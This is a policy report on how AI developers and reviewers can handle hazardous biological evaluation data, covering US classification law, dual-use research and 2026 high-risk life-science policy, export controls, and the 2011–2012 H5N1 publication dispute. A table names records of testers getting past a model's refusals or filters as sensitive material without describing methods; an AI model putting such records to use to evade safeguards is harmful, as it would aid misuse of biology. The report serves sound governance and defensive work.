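# Handling hazardous biological evaluation data without a classification regime

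## Why dangerous biology is mostly unclassified, and what AI evaluations add

Companies that build advanced AI models test whether those models could help someone cause biological harm. The concern is that AI may let a small group do what once took a government. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities once limited to state-sponsored programs spreading to new actors. It lists AI help with biological knowledge as one cause, along with AI design tools, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation.

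After testing, the developer usually publishes a conclusion in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. It may conclude that the model is safe enough in biology to release, perhaps with certain safeguards switched on. Reviewers outside the team that made this claim have to take it on trust unless they can see the evidence. But sharing the evidence is risky, because it would interest people who want to use biology to cause harm.

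Classification is a government's legal power to make information secret and limit access to people with a security clearance and a need to know. It covers almost none of the hazardous biological information discussed in this report.

### What the evidence consists of

Biological evaluation data is everything that a test of a model's dangerous biology abilities uses or produces. Some of it, such as the benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring models), exists before the test starts, and the rest accumulates during testing.

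| Material | What it holds | Why it is risky to circulate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and tasks | Items that specialists write to probe for dangerous knowledge or skill | A good set shows which problems specialists think are hard and important. Publication also spoils the test, because later models may train on it |
| Answers and marking guides | What a correct response contains | This is expert knowledge, already checked and gathered in one place |
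| Transcripts | Full exchanges between testers and the model | They may contain correct hazardous content, next to the wording that drew it out |
| Threat models | Accounts of who might attempt an attack and where help would matter most to them | An attacker could read one as a planning document |
| Scores | How well the model did, overall and by subject | An overall score gives little away. A fine breakdown shows what a particular model is good for |
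| Trial records | Notes and results from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help | They show where people got stuck and what got them moving again |
| Records of failed safeguards | Cases in which testers got past a model's refusals or filters | They stay useful to an attacker until the developer fixes the weakness, and may work on other models |

The riskiest material is often what a reviewer most needs, because an overall score means little to someone who cannot judge whether the questions were hard or the marking sound. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, European rules leave developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, what they document and what they tell the regulator. Methods, baselines and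 formats differ, so results are hard to compare between companies.

### How classification works

In the United States the general rules come from Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). An official may classify information only if four conditions hold at once:

1. The official has "original classification authority", which starts with the president and vice president and passes down through agency heads and the people they designate.
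2. The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information belongs to one of eight categories. One covers weapons of mass destruction, another scientific matters relating to national security.
4. The official reasonably expects disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Material is labeled Confidential, Secret or Top Secret depending on the severity of the expected damage. To see it, a person must be found eligible, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know.

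The main obstacle to classifying a developer's evaluation file would be the second condition, which concerns government ownership or control. The subject matter would qualify, and an official could probably describe the damage from disclosure. But a company that writes its own questions and runs them on its own model has produced nothing for the government, and the government does not control the result. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) lists only two exceptions to this ownership rule: information related to nuclear weapons, and patent applications whose disclosure might harm national security.

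The government may be able to classify a test if a federal agency commissions it or writes the questions. The order allows officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified items if the collection reveals an additional connection that meets the standard for classification. A question set assembled from scattered public papers could plausibly qualify. However, officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, and they must leave information unclassified if they seriously doubt the need for secrecy.

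Classification rules also limit the officials who use them, while a company that withholds an awkward test result for its own reasons faces no such limits. Under the White House order, officials may not classify information to hide an error, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. They must set a date or event for declassification, and people with authorized access can challenge a decision and appeal it to a panel drawn from several agencies.

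### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

The present American approach to scientific secrecy took shape in the Cold War. By the early 1980s, officials feared that the Soviet Union was gathering militarily useful results from open university research. A National Research Council panel led by Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University, addressed this concern in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report. The panel concluded that, for the largest share of university research, the benefits of total openness outweighed any near-term military benefit to the Soviet Union. It also concluded that some work clearly required classification, and that limited restrictions short of classification might be appropriate for a small "gray area" between the two.

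The panel drew that area narrowly. According to Imperiale and Relman (2017) in *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*, the research had to have dual-use applications and a short path to military use, and it had to offer adversaries a short-term advantage they were not believed to have already. The panel took its example from integrated circuits and did not explicitly consider biology. As one remedy, it proposed that researchers voluntarily limit the spread of their own results.

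The Reagan administration did not adopt the middle category. In September 1985 it issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories, which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. These results are to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, agencies must use classification, and they must consider whether it is needed before awarding a grant. They may not impose any other restriction unless a statute provides for one.

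So a federally funded result is either open or classified, unless Congress has provided otherwise. Later administrations kept this arrangement. Condoleezza Rice, as national security adviser, confirmed in 2001 that the directive remained in effect (*Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189*), and Ashton Carter reaffirmed it for the Defense Department in 2010.

AI evaluations do not fit neatly into this scheme. A university group that tests models with a federal grant is probably doing fundamental research, to which the directive applies in full. A developer that tests its own product is doing something much closer to the "proprietary research" that the directive distinguishes from fundamental research. It may keep its results private for commercial reasons, but the directive does not require it to publish or guard them.

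If a developer gives the file to a federal agency, anyone may request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The National Academies point out that the act covers information an agency holds even if the government does not own it. The agency has to release unclassified material unless a statutory exemption applies. One may well apply to hazardous evaluation data, but the developer has to consider this before sharing the file.

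### The nuclear contrast

American law treats nuclear weapons information in nearly the opposite way. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category. New information that fits this definition is commonly called "born secret" because, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), it counts as classified from the start, until the Energy Department's Director of Classification decides its status.

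The department may classify nuclear information that a person generated without any government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can do this, in writing, and the department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register. Despite the presumption of secrecy, the Director must weigh how widely the information is already known, whether it would help terrorists and whether publication would benefit the public, and may not classify it if significant doubt remains.

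No comparable statute covers pathogens. The same nuclear regulations generally presume that information in the basic sciences, including biology and medicine, is unclassified. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on who may possess dangerous biological agents, but according to the National Academies, the resulting program sets no requirements for disseminating research results.

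### Why classification suits biology badly

Microbiologists Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan and David Relman of Stanford University argue that classification is neither practical nor appropriate for findings from work "born in an open, multinational, and non-governmental setting". Their objection would apply to any attempt by Congress to extend the nuclear model to biology.

Part of their case is that most of the federal agencies that fund life-science research do not support classified work, so much of the field has no ready place to keep secret results. They also note that equipment is fairly cheap, school laboratories use techniques that only sophisticated laboratories could manage in the 1990s, and scientists post results online before any journal has reviewed them. A clearance system run by one government would reach only some of the people who produce dangerous findings,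 and it would shut out many who could use those findings for protection.

They still want some controls, and propose reviving the Corson panel's gray area and applying it to biology. A group of scientists, policy and security specialists, and members of the public would decide what to control and who may see it. They doubt that a government should hold the material, because scientists and foreign partners might not trust one that did, and they suggest a role for scientific societies. They expect that every member of the group would need a security clearance to judge the risks well, so this alternative to classification would still rely on classified information about the threat.

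Participants at a 2017 workshop objected to relying on secrecy alone. According to the National Academies account, they wanted more effort put into establishing what is dangerous and countering it through regulation or technical means. They also observed that other countries now fund and publish research that could be misused, which limits what American restraint can achieve. Imperiale and Relman concede that absolute control is impossible, but they argue that barriers can discourage some people who wish to do harm and slow down others, and that the delay is worth having. That seems right for material that is hard to reconstruct, but much less so for material that a competent outsider could assemble in a week.

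Their argument applies fairly well to AI evaluations, except that a developer's test file does not come from an open setting, since companies guard it from the start. The file is still non-governmental, and the people competent to check it are spread across universities, nonprofits and several countries' government bodies. Classifying it would exclude many of them. Imperiale and Relman also noticed that hazardous findings can come from modelling and data analysis without laboratory work, and that people who do such work often fall outside biosafety oversight and know little of its history. An AI company's testing team can be in much the same position.

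### Where classification does reach biology

Some biological information is classified, however. During the 2011–2012 dispute over publishing the H5N1 influenza papers, the government's biosecurity advisers reversed their position after receiving, among other things, security information in a classified briefing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. The public cannot know how much more is classified. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that the heads of some research agencies had received original classification authority, and raised the possibility that they might use it on basic research.

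Federal policy has kept classification as a last resort. Dual-use research of concern is legitimate life-science work whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious and broad harm. Under the 2012 federal policy on such research, agencies were to try other ways of reducing the risk first. They were to consider asking for voluntary redaction (the removal of chosen details before publication), classifying the research or ending its funding only if those measures proved insufficient. Guidance from 2017 on enhanced pandemic pathogens recommended the same approach to publication. Researchers can also raise the question of classification themselves. According to the National Academies, most government grants for unclassified technical work require researchers who think their results warrant classification to limit the spread of those results and contact an agency with the authority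 to decide.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to share assessments with developers and researchers as appropriate. The order does not mention biology, but it shows that classification becomes straightforward when the government runs the test, because the results then meet the ownership condition.

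### Information hazards and attention hazards

People who handle hazardous biological data outside a classification system need another way to describe what makes it dangerous. Most use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

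Bostrom divided information hazards by the form the information takes. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *types of information hazards*, reproduces his definitions. A data hazard lies in specific details, while an idea hazard lies in a general idea that is risky even without them. An attention hazard arises when someone merely points to a potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already "known", because people then know where to look.

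Evaluation data can be hazardous even without the answers, because a question set or a chart of scores by narrow topic can still direct a reader to the subjects that specialists worry about most. A conspicuous gap in a document can also show readers where the sensitive material was. The nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations address a version of this problem. They bar people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on suspected secrets in the open literature, because a comment could reveal that the information is classified or technically accurate.

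Some biologists apply similar caution to their own writing. The 2018 article *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* omits citations for one passage because each link to an already public hazard makes dangerous technical details a little easier to find. Taken to its limit, this principle would rule out most public discussion of biological risk, including system cards, because warning people about a capability draws some attention to it.

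A more workable test is who gains from disclosure. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue that biological information, more than biological materials, is increasingly the main security concern, and that existing security approaches in biology manage it poorly. They recommend anticipating the hazard before the work begins, considering how much new information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. By that standard, reviewers and the general public should receive different material, because a reviewer may need the transcripts to judge a safety claim and most readers of a system card do not.

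Without classification, holders of biological evaluation data keep those audiences apart through research policy, export rules, redaction, benchmarks with unpublished questions, vetting, access agreements and controlled access for reviewers. Controlled access means sharing material on stated terms with people whose identity and purpose have been checked.

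## What dual-use research policy and export rules require

Someone in the United States who holds biological evaluation data has two sets of rules to check. Federal research policy attaches conditions to government funding for the life sciences. Export control restricts the transfer of some technical information to foreign nationals, whoever paid for the work. The research policy probably does not bind an AI developer that tests its own model on its own computers, but the export rules might.

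### The March 2012 policy

The United States adopted its first government-wide policy on dual-use research of concern in March 2012, during the dispute over the H5N1 influenza papers. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), it covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. The policy applied only to projects that involved both a listed agent or toxin and a listed category of experiment. Aftergood (2012) reported in *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* that officials chose agents that "pose the greatest risks of deliberate misuse".

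Funding agencies did most of the work. Under the procedure that the Congressional Research Service described in 2013, an agency reviewed all the life-science projects it sponsored to identify those that met the definition. It then weighed their risks and benefits, including any risk from open access to the results, and wrote a risk mitigation plan with the researcher or the institution. The plan might change the experiments, add progress reviews or specify how the researchers would communicate their results. For new projects, the agency could make the plan a condition of the grant. For projects already under way, it could amend the agreement or ask the researcher to cooperate voluntarily. Voluntary redaction, classification and loss of funding were last resorts.

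The National Institutes of Health (NIH) found 381 external and 404 internal projects that used covered agents. It designated 10 of them, all external, as dual-use research of concern. Seven of those involved influenza virus.

Only about one project in eighty received the label. That ratio is weak evidence of how much hazardous work NIH was funding, because the search started from the list. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the list omitted some pathogens that other federal programs treated as serious threats. It also thought the policy was unlikely to catch work outside the life sciences that makes a listed pathogen easier to misuse. An AI model that gives biological help could be an example. The policy did not cover privately funded research. At the time, the federal government paid for about 53 percent of the country's basic research and 39 percent of its applied research.

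*High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, gives figures for later years. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024. HHS agencies tell the White House what risks they identify and what measures they take, but they do not publish this information. GAO recommended that they share more of it, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. Some officials supported releasing general information, and those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention added that HHS should consider the security risks when deciding what to release. The agencies holding these records largely decide who sees them, as a developer does with its test file.

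### Whether the 2024 policy ever applied

The government added to the 2012 policy twice. A policy published in the Federal Register (2014) required institutions that received federal life-science funds and worked with the 15 agents to set up an "institutional review entity", a committee that checks projects for dual-use concerns. Guidance from 2017 recommended that departments review work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before funding it. GAO reports that NIH had referred only four projects for department-level review at HHS since 2018. Three became acceptable for funding after changes, and HHS did not fund the fourth.

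In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a policy that would bring both kinds of research under one process from May 6, 2025. Institutions had prepared to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On May 5, 2025, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*.

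The order directed OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. In the meantime, agencies were to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States and end funding for such research in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and the order targeted work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The order also directed OSTP to develop a strategy for research conducted without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

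Sources differ on whether the 2024 policy took effect in the gap. NIH evidently thought it had not. In its May 7 notice, *Implementation Update* (2025), it rescinded its implementation plans and called the policy "proposed". Two days later, the Congressional Research Service knew of no other agency that had told its grantees how it would carry out the order. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that handles public health emergencies, still used the 2012 definition after the order on its web page, *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*.

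Other documents suggest the opposite. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), which the University of North Texas's health campus approved in January 2026, treats oversight of both dual-use research and enhanced pathogens as a current federal mandate. But the charter combines the title of the 2014 policy with terms from the 2024 one, so it is poor evidence of which was in force. The government's replacement policy is stronger evidence. It replaces the 2024 policy "including the oversight described in" the 2012, 2014 and 2017 documents, which suggests that the 2024 policy had already absorbed them.

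Most likely, the 2024 policy never operated at NIH, and parts of the older system remained in use until July 2026. Practice at other agencies is less clear. Either way, an institution that based its data-handling rules on the 2024 policy should revisit them, because that policy is no longer current.

### The policy of July 20, 2026

The replacement arrived more than ten months after the order's deadline. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) abandons the list of 15 agents. As Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, it relies on the potential consequences of the research instead. It covers work with any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin capable of causing harm, and it prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This is research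 that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. The agent's harmful consequences increase.
2. The agent disrupts a beneficial immune response or makes immunization less effective.
3. The agent resists useful preventive measures or treatments, or more easily evades detection.
4. The agent becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate.
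5. The agent's range of hosts, or the tissues it infects, changes.
6. A human, animal or plant population becomes more susceptible to the agent.
7. Researchers generate or reconstitute an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The definition of that phrase mentions information hazards, and researchers must consider "informational" risks when they assess a project. Federal policy now therefore treats knowledge as something that can be part of the danger, but only in connection with research on a biological agent. The policy does not define "dual-use research of concern", and that older label no longer appears to trigger its own federal procedure.

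A project that could produce one of the seven outcomes may still receive federal money after review. The lead researcher must first attest in writing whether the proposal meets either definition. A designated official at the institution certifies the application. If the researcher thinks the proposal may qualify, the institutional review entity helps prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis. If an agency is considering funding the proposal, the researcher and the entity must also submit a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan.

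The review entity needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. Institutions must also protect any sensitive information that members see, and the policy suggests non-disclosure agreements as one way to do this. A developer that shows unpublished test material to outside reviewers needs a similar arrangement, with a small group screened for conflicts and bound by a contract.

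Agencies then send the assessment to a single independent review body that serves the whole government. Its members are to include specialists in fields such as microbiology, medicine, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. The body should normally make its recommendation within 90 days, but the funding agency makes the final decision. The body publishes an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out information that might compromise security or confidential business interests.

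Each year, the body may also randomly audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations, in which researchers declare that their work falls outside the definitions. That is a maximum, so the body could audit very few and still comply. If a negative attestation is deliberately false, the recipient can lose its federal research funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Award terms must also make compliance material to the government's payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for federal money.

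The provisions on publication are much milder. If a journal advises authors to identify covered research in their cover letters, authors must describe their precautions and the status of the institutional review. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. According to ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the government does not intend to impede publication of basic or applied research.

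Two other provisions could restrict publication more. A mitigation plan may require researchers to inform a journal before submitting a manuscript, or to manage information in other ways, and an agency can make the plan a condition of funding. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security. The policy does not specify who decides whether an unclassified result would do so, and it is unclear how this duty fits with NSDD-189's protection of unclassified fundamental research.

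Scientists gave the policy a mixed reception. Even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that its vague wording would complicate the rules, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). For example, research has "the potential" to produce a listed outcome if experts would generally expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", a threshold that two competent committees could easily interpret differently. The old list missed some dangerous work, but a researcher could check it in a few minutes.

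Much of the system also depends on later steps. Counted from July 20, the main deadlines are as follows.

| Due | Required step |
|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 | Agencies establish the independent review body |
| November 17, 2026 | The Director of National Intelligence and three cabinet secretaries establish a list of entities of concern. Funding agencies issue guidance to research institutions |
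| January 16, 2027 | Institutions establish review entities and name a contact. Agencies add the compliance terms to awards |

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the list, the guidance or the review body. Officials may not have missed the deadlines, however. The policy requires them to publish the list only "as appropriate", so they may have drawn one up without releasing it. Another passage allows agencies 180 days for their own guidance, so they would have until January. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), research already flagged as potentially dangerous remains paused until the new arrangements are in place.

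### Where AI evaluations fall

The 2026 policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even if it uses software to design novel biological agents, "unless it involves an entity of concern". The policy does apply if a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent that came out of such work. OSTP will convene an interagency group to monitor developments in AI. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* contrasts this with a prohibition on funding for biological research that uses AI, which the administration did not impose.

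Running a benchmark on a model and questioning it to see what it will reveal are both purely computational, so neither falls under the prohibition, even if the questions concern all seven outcomes and the transcripts contain correct answers. A university with federal life-science funding must still check all of its life-science research against the policy's definitions, and the policy defines life-science research broadly enough to include bioinformatics. A university group that builds a biology benchmark will therefore probably have to complete the paperwork, even if the check is straightforward.

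The exception for entities of concern covers research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. It could cause more trouble because a federally funded benchmark project with a foreign partner may need to check the official list to know whether its work is allowed.

The policy binds researchers and institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences, which is the main limit on its reach over private AI developers. Its definition of a research institution includes companies, so a developer that accepted such a grant would take on the same duties as a university. A developer without one is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, and only if it conducts the kinds of research that the policy covers. The government warns that failure to do so may affect future eligibility for federal funding and contracts.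 That warning might matter to a company that sells models to federal agencies, but it hardly applies to tests done entirely on a computer.

The federal policy on high-risk biology leaves most of the handling of biological evaluation data to the developer. It does not govern who may read a developer's question set, where the developer stores transcripts or how finely it breaks down published scores. Under the policy, a developer can send records of failed safeguards to an outside reviewer, with or without a strict contract, or refuse to show them to anyone. Other laws or contracts may limit these choices.

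A university that receives federal life-science funds, however, must assess any uplift study it runs in a laboratory, even if a developer pays for it. Each year, the university must also report any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work to its main federal life-science funder, which treats the report as proprietary business information where appropriate. An uplift study that avoids such work would not need to appear in the report, but the university would still have to establish that the study avoids it, and its review entity might ask to see the protocols.

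The government acknowledges in a footnote to the policy that its authority over private research is incomplete. It says that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American entities would require further legislation, and that an interagency group will explore the options. Even a law extending the present definitions to private laboratories might not help with AI evaluation data, because the definitions cover what researchers do with a biological agent, while the hazard in a test file is what someone could learn by reading it.

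### Export control

Export controls can apply to a privately funded file. The 2026 policy expressly leaves existing regulations in force. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations apply to technologies and technical information on the Commerce Control List. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of March 2013 the list included the pathogens and toxins covered by the 2012 dual-use policy, and a person who broke the rules could face fines or imprisonment. Anyone holding a file should check the current text of the rules before relying on this 2013 account.

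The export regulations exempted fundamental research, defined much as in NSDD-189. To qualify, research had to be free of prepublication review, except checks to protect proprietary information or patent rights. If the government required a review for national security reasons, the research no longer counted as fundamental, and the regulations could apply to it.

This conflicted with dual-use policy, because a mitigation plan under the 2012 policy might include prepublication review or limits on distribution, and either could complicate a project's position under export law. Some universities already refused federal funding that came with such a review. The 2026 policy may create the same difficulty, because its mitigation plans can also control how researchers share information. Notifying a journal in advance seems less likely to forfeit the exemption than giving an agency the right to screen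 a manuscript, but the policy does not settle this.

This could penalize careful developers of AI evaluations. If a university group writes a biology benchmark with federal money and agrees to let the agency check it for security risks before release, the group may lose the exemption because it accepted the check. A less careful group that publishes its questions without consulting anyone would have a better claim to the exemption.

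A private developer probably could not use the exemption for its internal test file, since companies do not ordinarily publish that material. Publishing a system card would not obviously change the status of material left out of it. The developer would then have to determine whether the file's contents fall under the Control List. An overall score almost certainly would not, but detailed technical answers about a listed pathogen might, as might transcripts in which a model gives them. If the file contained both kinds of material, the developer would have to separate them or apply the stricter treatment to everything.

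Export rules can apply even if the file never leaves the country. The regulations treat a transfer of controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", on the same terms as any other export. According to the Congressional Research Service, foreign nationals might need a license to work on a project that had lost the fundamental research exemption, or be unable to take part at all. Equivalent research without a security review would probably not raise this problem.

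For an AI developer, the rule could apply to its own staff as well as to outsiders. An employee in California who shows a controlled transcript to a foreign colleague, or to a visiting reviewer from an allied government, may have made an export. The 2026 research policy's restrictions on entities of concern, by contrast, depend on research taking place abroad. A foreign specialist working in Boston could therefore fall outside those restrictions and still need an export license to read the transcript.

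A developer should determine whether a file contains controlled information before it invites reviewers, since a non-disclosure agreement does not replace an export license. If it does, the developer can apply for a license or remove the controlled details before sharing the file. Removing them is probably quicker, but the reviewer may then be unable to judge the test.

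## The 2011–2012 dispute over publishing the H5N1 papers

In December 2011 the US government asked two scientific journals to leave details out of papers on bird flu. It promised to find a secure way to share those details with the scientists and health officials who needed them. It never produced one, and four months later it dropped the request. The argument over who could read the findings began after the findings already existed, and someone holding a finished AI evaluation is in the same position.

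H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. By February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service. The true death rate may be lower, because people with mild illness often don't see a doctor. Nearly all known patients had caught the virus from poultry, and health officials feared a version that would pass easily from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans in flu research.

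NIH had funded both teams. Each submitted its paper to a journal in another country, Fouchier's to the American journal *Science* and Kawaoka's to the British journal *Nature*, so no single government had authority over both a team and its publisher.

### The first review

Fouchier announced his results at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. The Congressional Research Service found that NIH did not realize either team's results could be misused until the manuscripts reached the journals.

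Neither team had evaded the rules. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in the ethics of security-sensitive research, said in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking any rule. Fouchier had even sat on the advisory board for the Netherlands' 2007 code of conduct on biosecurity. The requirements he had met covered laboratory safety, and the dispute began when he wanted to publish.

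In October 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on life-science research that could be misused, reviewed both papers. Its members included biologists, lawyers and security specialists. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp 2012) reports that they held Secret clearances and that all 23 supported redaction. In a recommendation made public on December 20, the board asked the journals to publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. It also asked the researchers to explain the public health purpose of the work and the precautions they had taken.

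The board could advise but had no legal power to control publication or order changes (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). HHS adopted the board's recommendation but had no authority over the journals either. It had earlier asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a 2005 paper about a possible attack on the food supply, and the journal published it anyway.

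This time both journals agreed to wait, but according to Holtcamp, *Science* did so on the condition that the government supply a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing details to all responsible scientists who requested them for their work. HHS replied that the government would set up secure access for people with a legitimate need, but the system on which the redaction now depended did not yet exist.

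In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might help H5N1 spread between mammals. They later extended the pause to about a year. It gave officials time to think about future research but did not settle whether to publish the two finished papers.

### How the board came to reverse itself

In February 2012, WHO brought a small group of public health and flu experts together in Geneva, where the researchers clarified their findings and the group discussed unpublished data. Holtcamp reports that 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries then signed a letter calling for full publication after some preparation. According to the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), WHO recommended publishing only after work on biosecurity and on how to explain the research to the public.

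The European Union's disease agency, ECDC, took a similar view at the end of the month. Its *Laboratory-created A(H5N1) viruses transmissible between ferrets* (2012) supported open publication but noted that nobody yet knew how severe a disease the new viruses caused in animals.

HHS continued to support redaction for the moment, but NIH asked both authors to revise their manuscripts to include the information that had emerged in Geneva. The board met again in closed session on March 29 and 30. Its members questioned the authors, journal editors, flu specialists and security experts. They also saw unpublished data on the virus's spread in the wild and received a classified briefing.

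The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's revised paper after further scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side. The board favored unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. The majority thought the revised papers still raised concerns but met neither condition. They expected the findings to help health agencies watch for dangerous strains and plan vaccine stockpiles. They also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect them.

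The revisions themselves made some difference. According to *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota, Fouchier's new version made clear that the airborne virus had not killed the ferrets. The board still advised him to leave out any additional information that would enable someone to make a more dangerous virus.

The six dissenters concluded from the same manuscript that it would immediately and directly enable misuse. They also doubted that the benefits would arrive soon. They argued that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread, and that too much attention to laboratory findings might distract health officials from more important changes in nature.

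Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, told Holtcamp that the board reversed its position because there was no good international way to send the details to those who needed them and "no agency was willing to take it on". The official findings do not list this among the reasons to publish, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the board never ranked the factors it considered.

The votes suggest that Berns was partly right. No access system existed for either paper, so a purely practical objection to redaction would have applied equally to both. Yet six members willing to release Kawaoka's paper opposed releasing Fouchier's, so their estimates of the danger must have mattered too.

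On April 20, NIH announced that the HHS secretary agreed with the board, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. By then the government had issued its 2012 policy on dual-use research, which moved such reviews to the start of a project.

### Why nobody could deliver the missing details

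Both sides in the March vote agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive findings with selected people. The board had asked for one at its first review and again at its second, because it expected more papers of this kind very soon. The government had about three months between the two decisions to design a system, and newspapers around the world were already discussing the findings.

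Any system for sharing the details only with selected recipients would first have needed a rule for who qualified. The board wanted to reach people with a "legitimate need to know", including health officials abroad, while *Science* wanted to include every responsible scientist who asked. Almost any established flu researcher could have met the journal's test, but the board's would have required someone to examine what each applicant would do with the details. Nobody had settled who would apply either test to a laboratory in a country with H5N1 outbreaks, or what would happen to a recipient who passed the details to a colleague. Serving flu surveillance worldwide might also have required too many recipients to keep the details secret.

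The board's chair, Paul Keim, a geneticist at Northern Arizona University, tried to reassure foreign scientists. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts his explanation that the board did not mean to keep the details from people who needed them, or to let the United States dominate a global issue. But if an American agency had chosen who could read the details, other countries could easily have seen it as doing both.

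American law offered little help in restricting access to the papers. The 1985 directive on fundamental research, NSDD-189, left a choice between open publication and classification. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes classification as impractical for these papers because the teams had worked in an unclassified setting. Ron Atlas, a biologist at the University of Louisville, also pointed out to Holtcamp that the United States can classify only its own research. Asking the journals to cooperate voluntarily avoided a direct conflict with the directive, but it gave no one the authority to run a distribution list or punish a leak. Experts at a WHO meeting in Geneva also found that national laws and international agreements would complicate any system for selective access.

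Export controls would have worked against the board's purpose, because details that authors withhold from publication can lose the exemption for fundamental research. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, an article about the later synthesis of a different virus, argues that the controls would have kept the H5N1 details from international public health partners, who were among the people the board most wanted to reach. Officials could in principle have licensed the sharing of those details, but that would have added another layer of vetting to a system that already had no one to run it.

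A federal agency that controlled access to the details would also have needed an exemption under the Freedom of Information Act to refuse requests for them.

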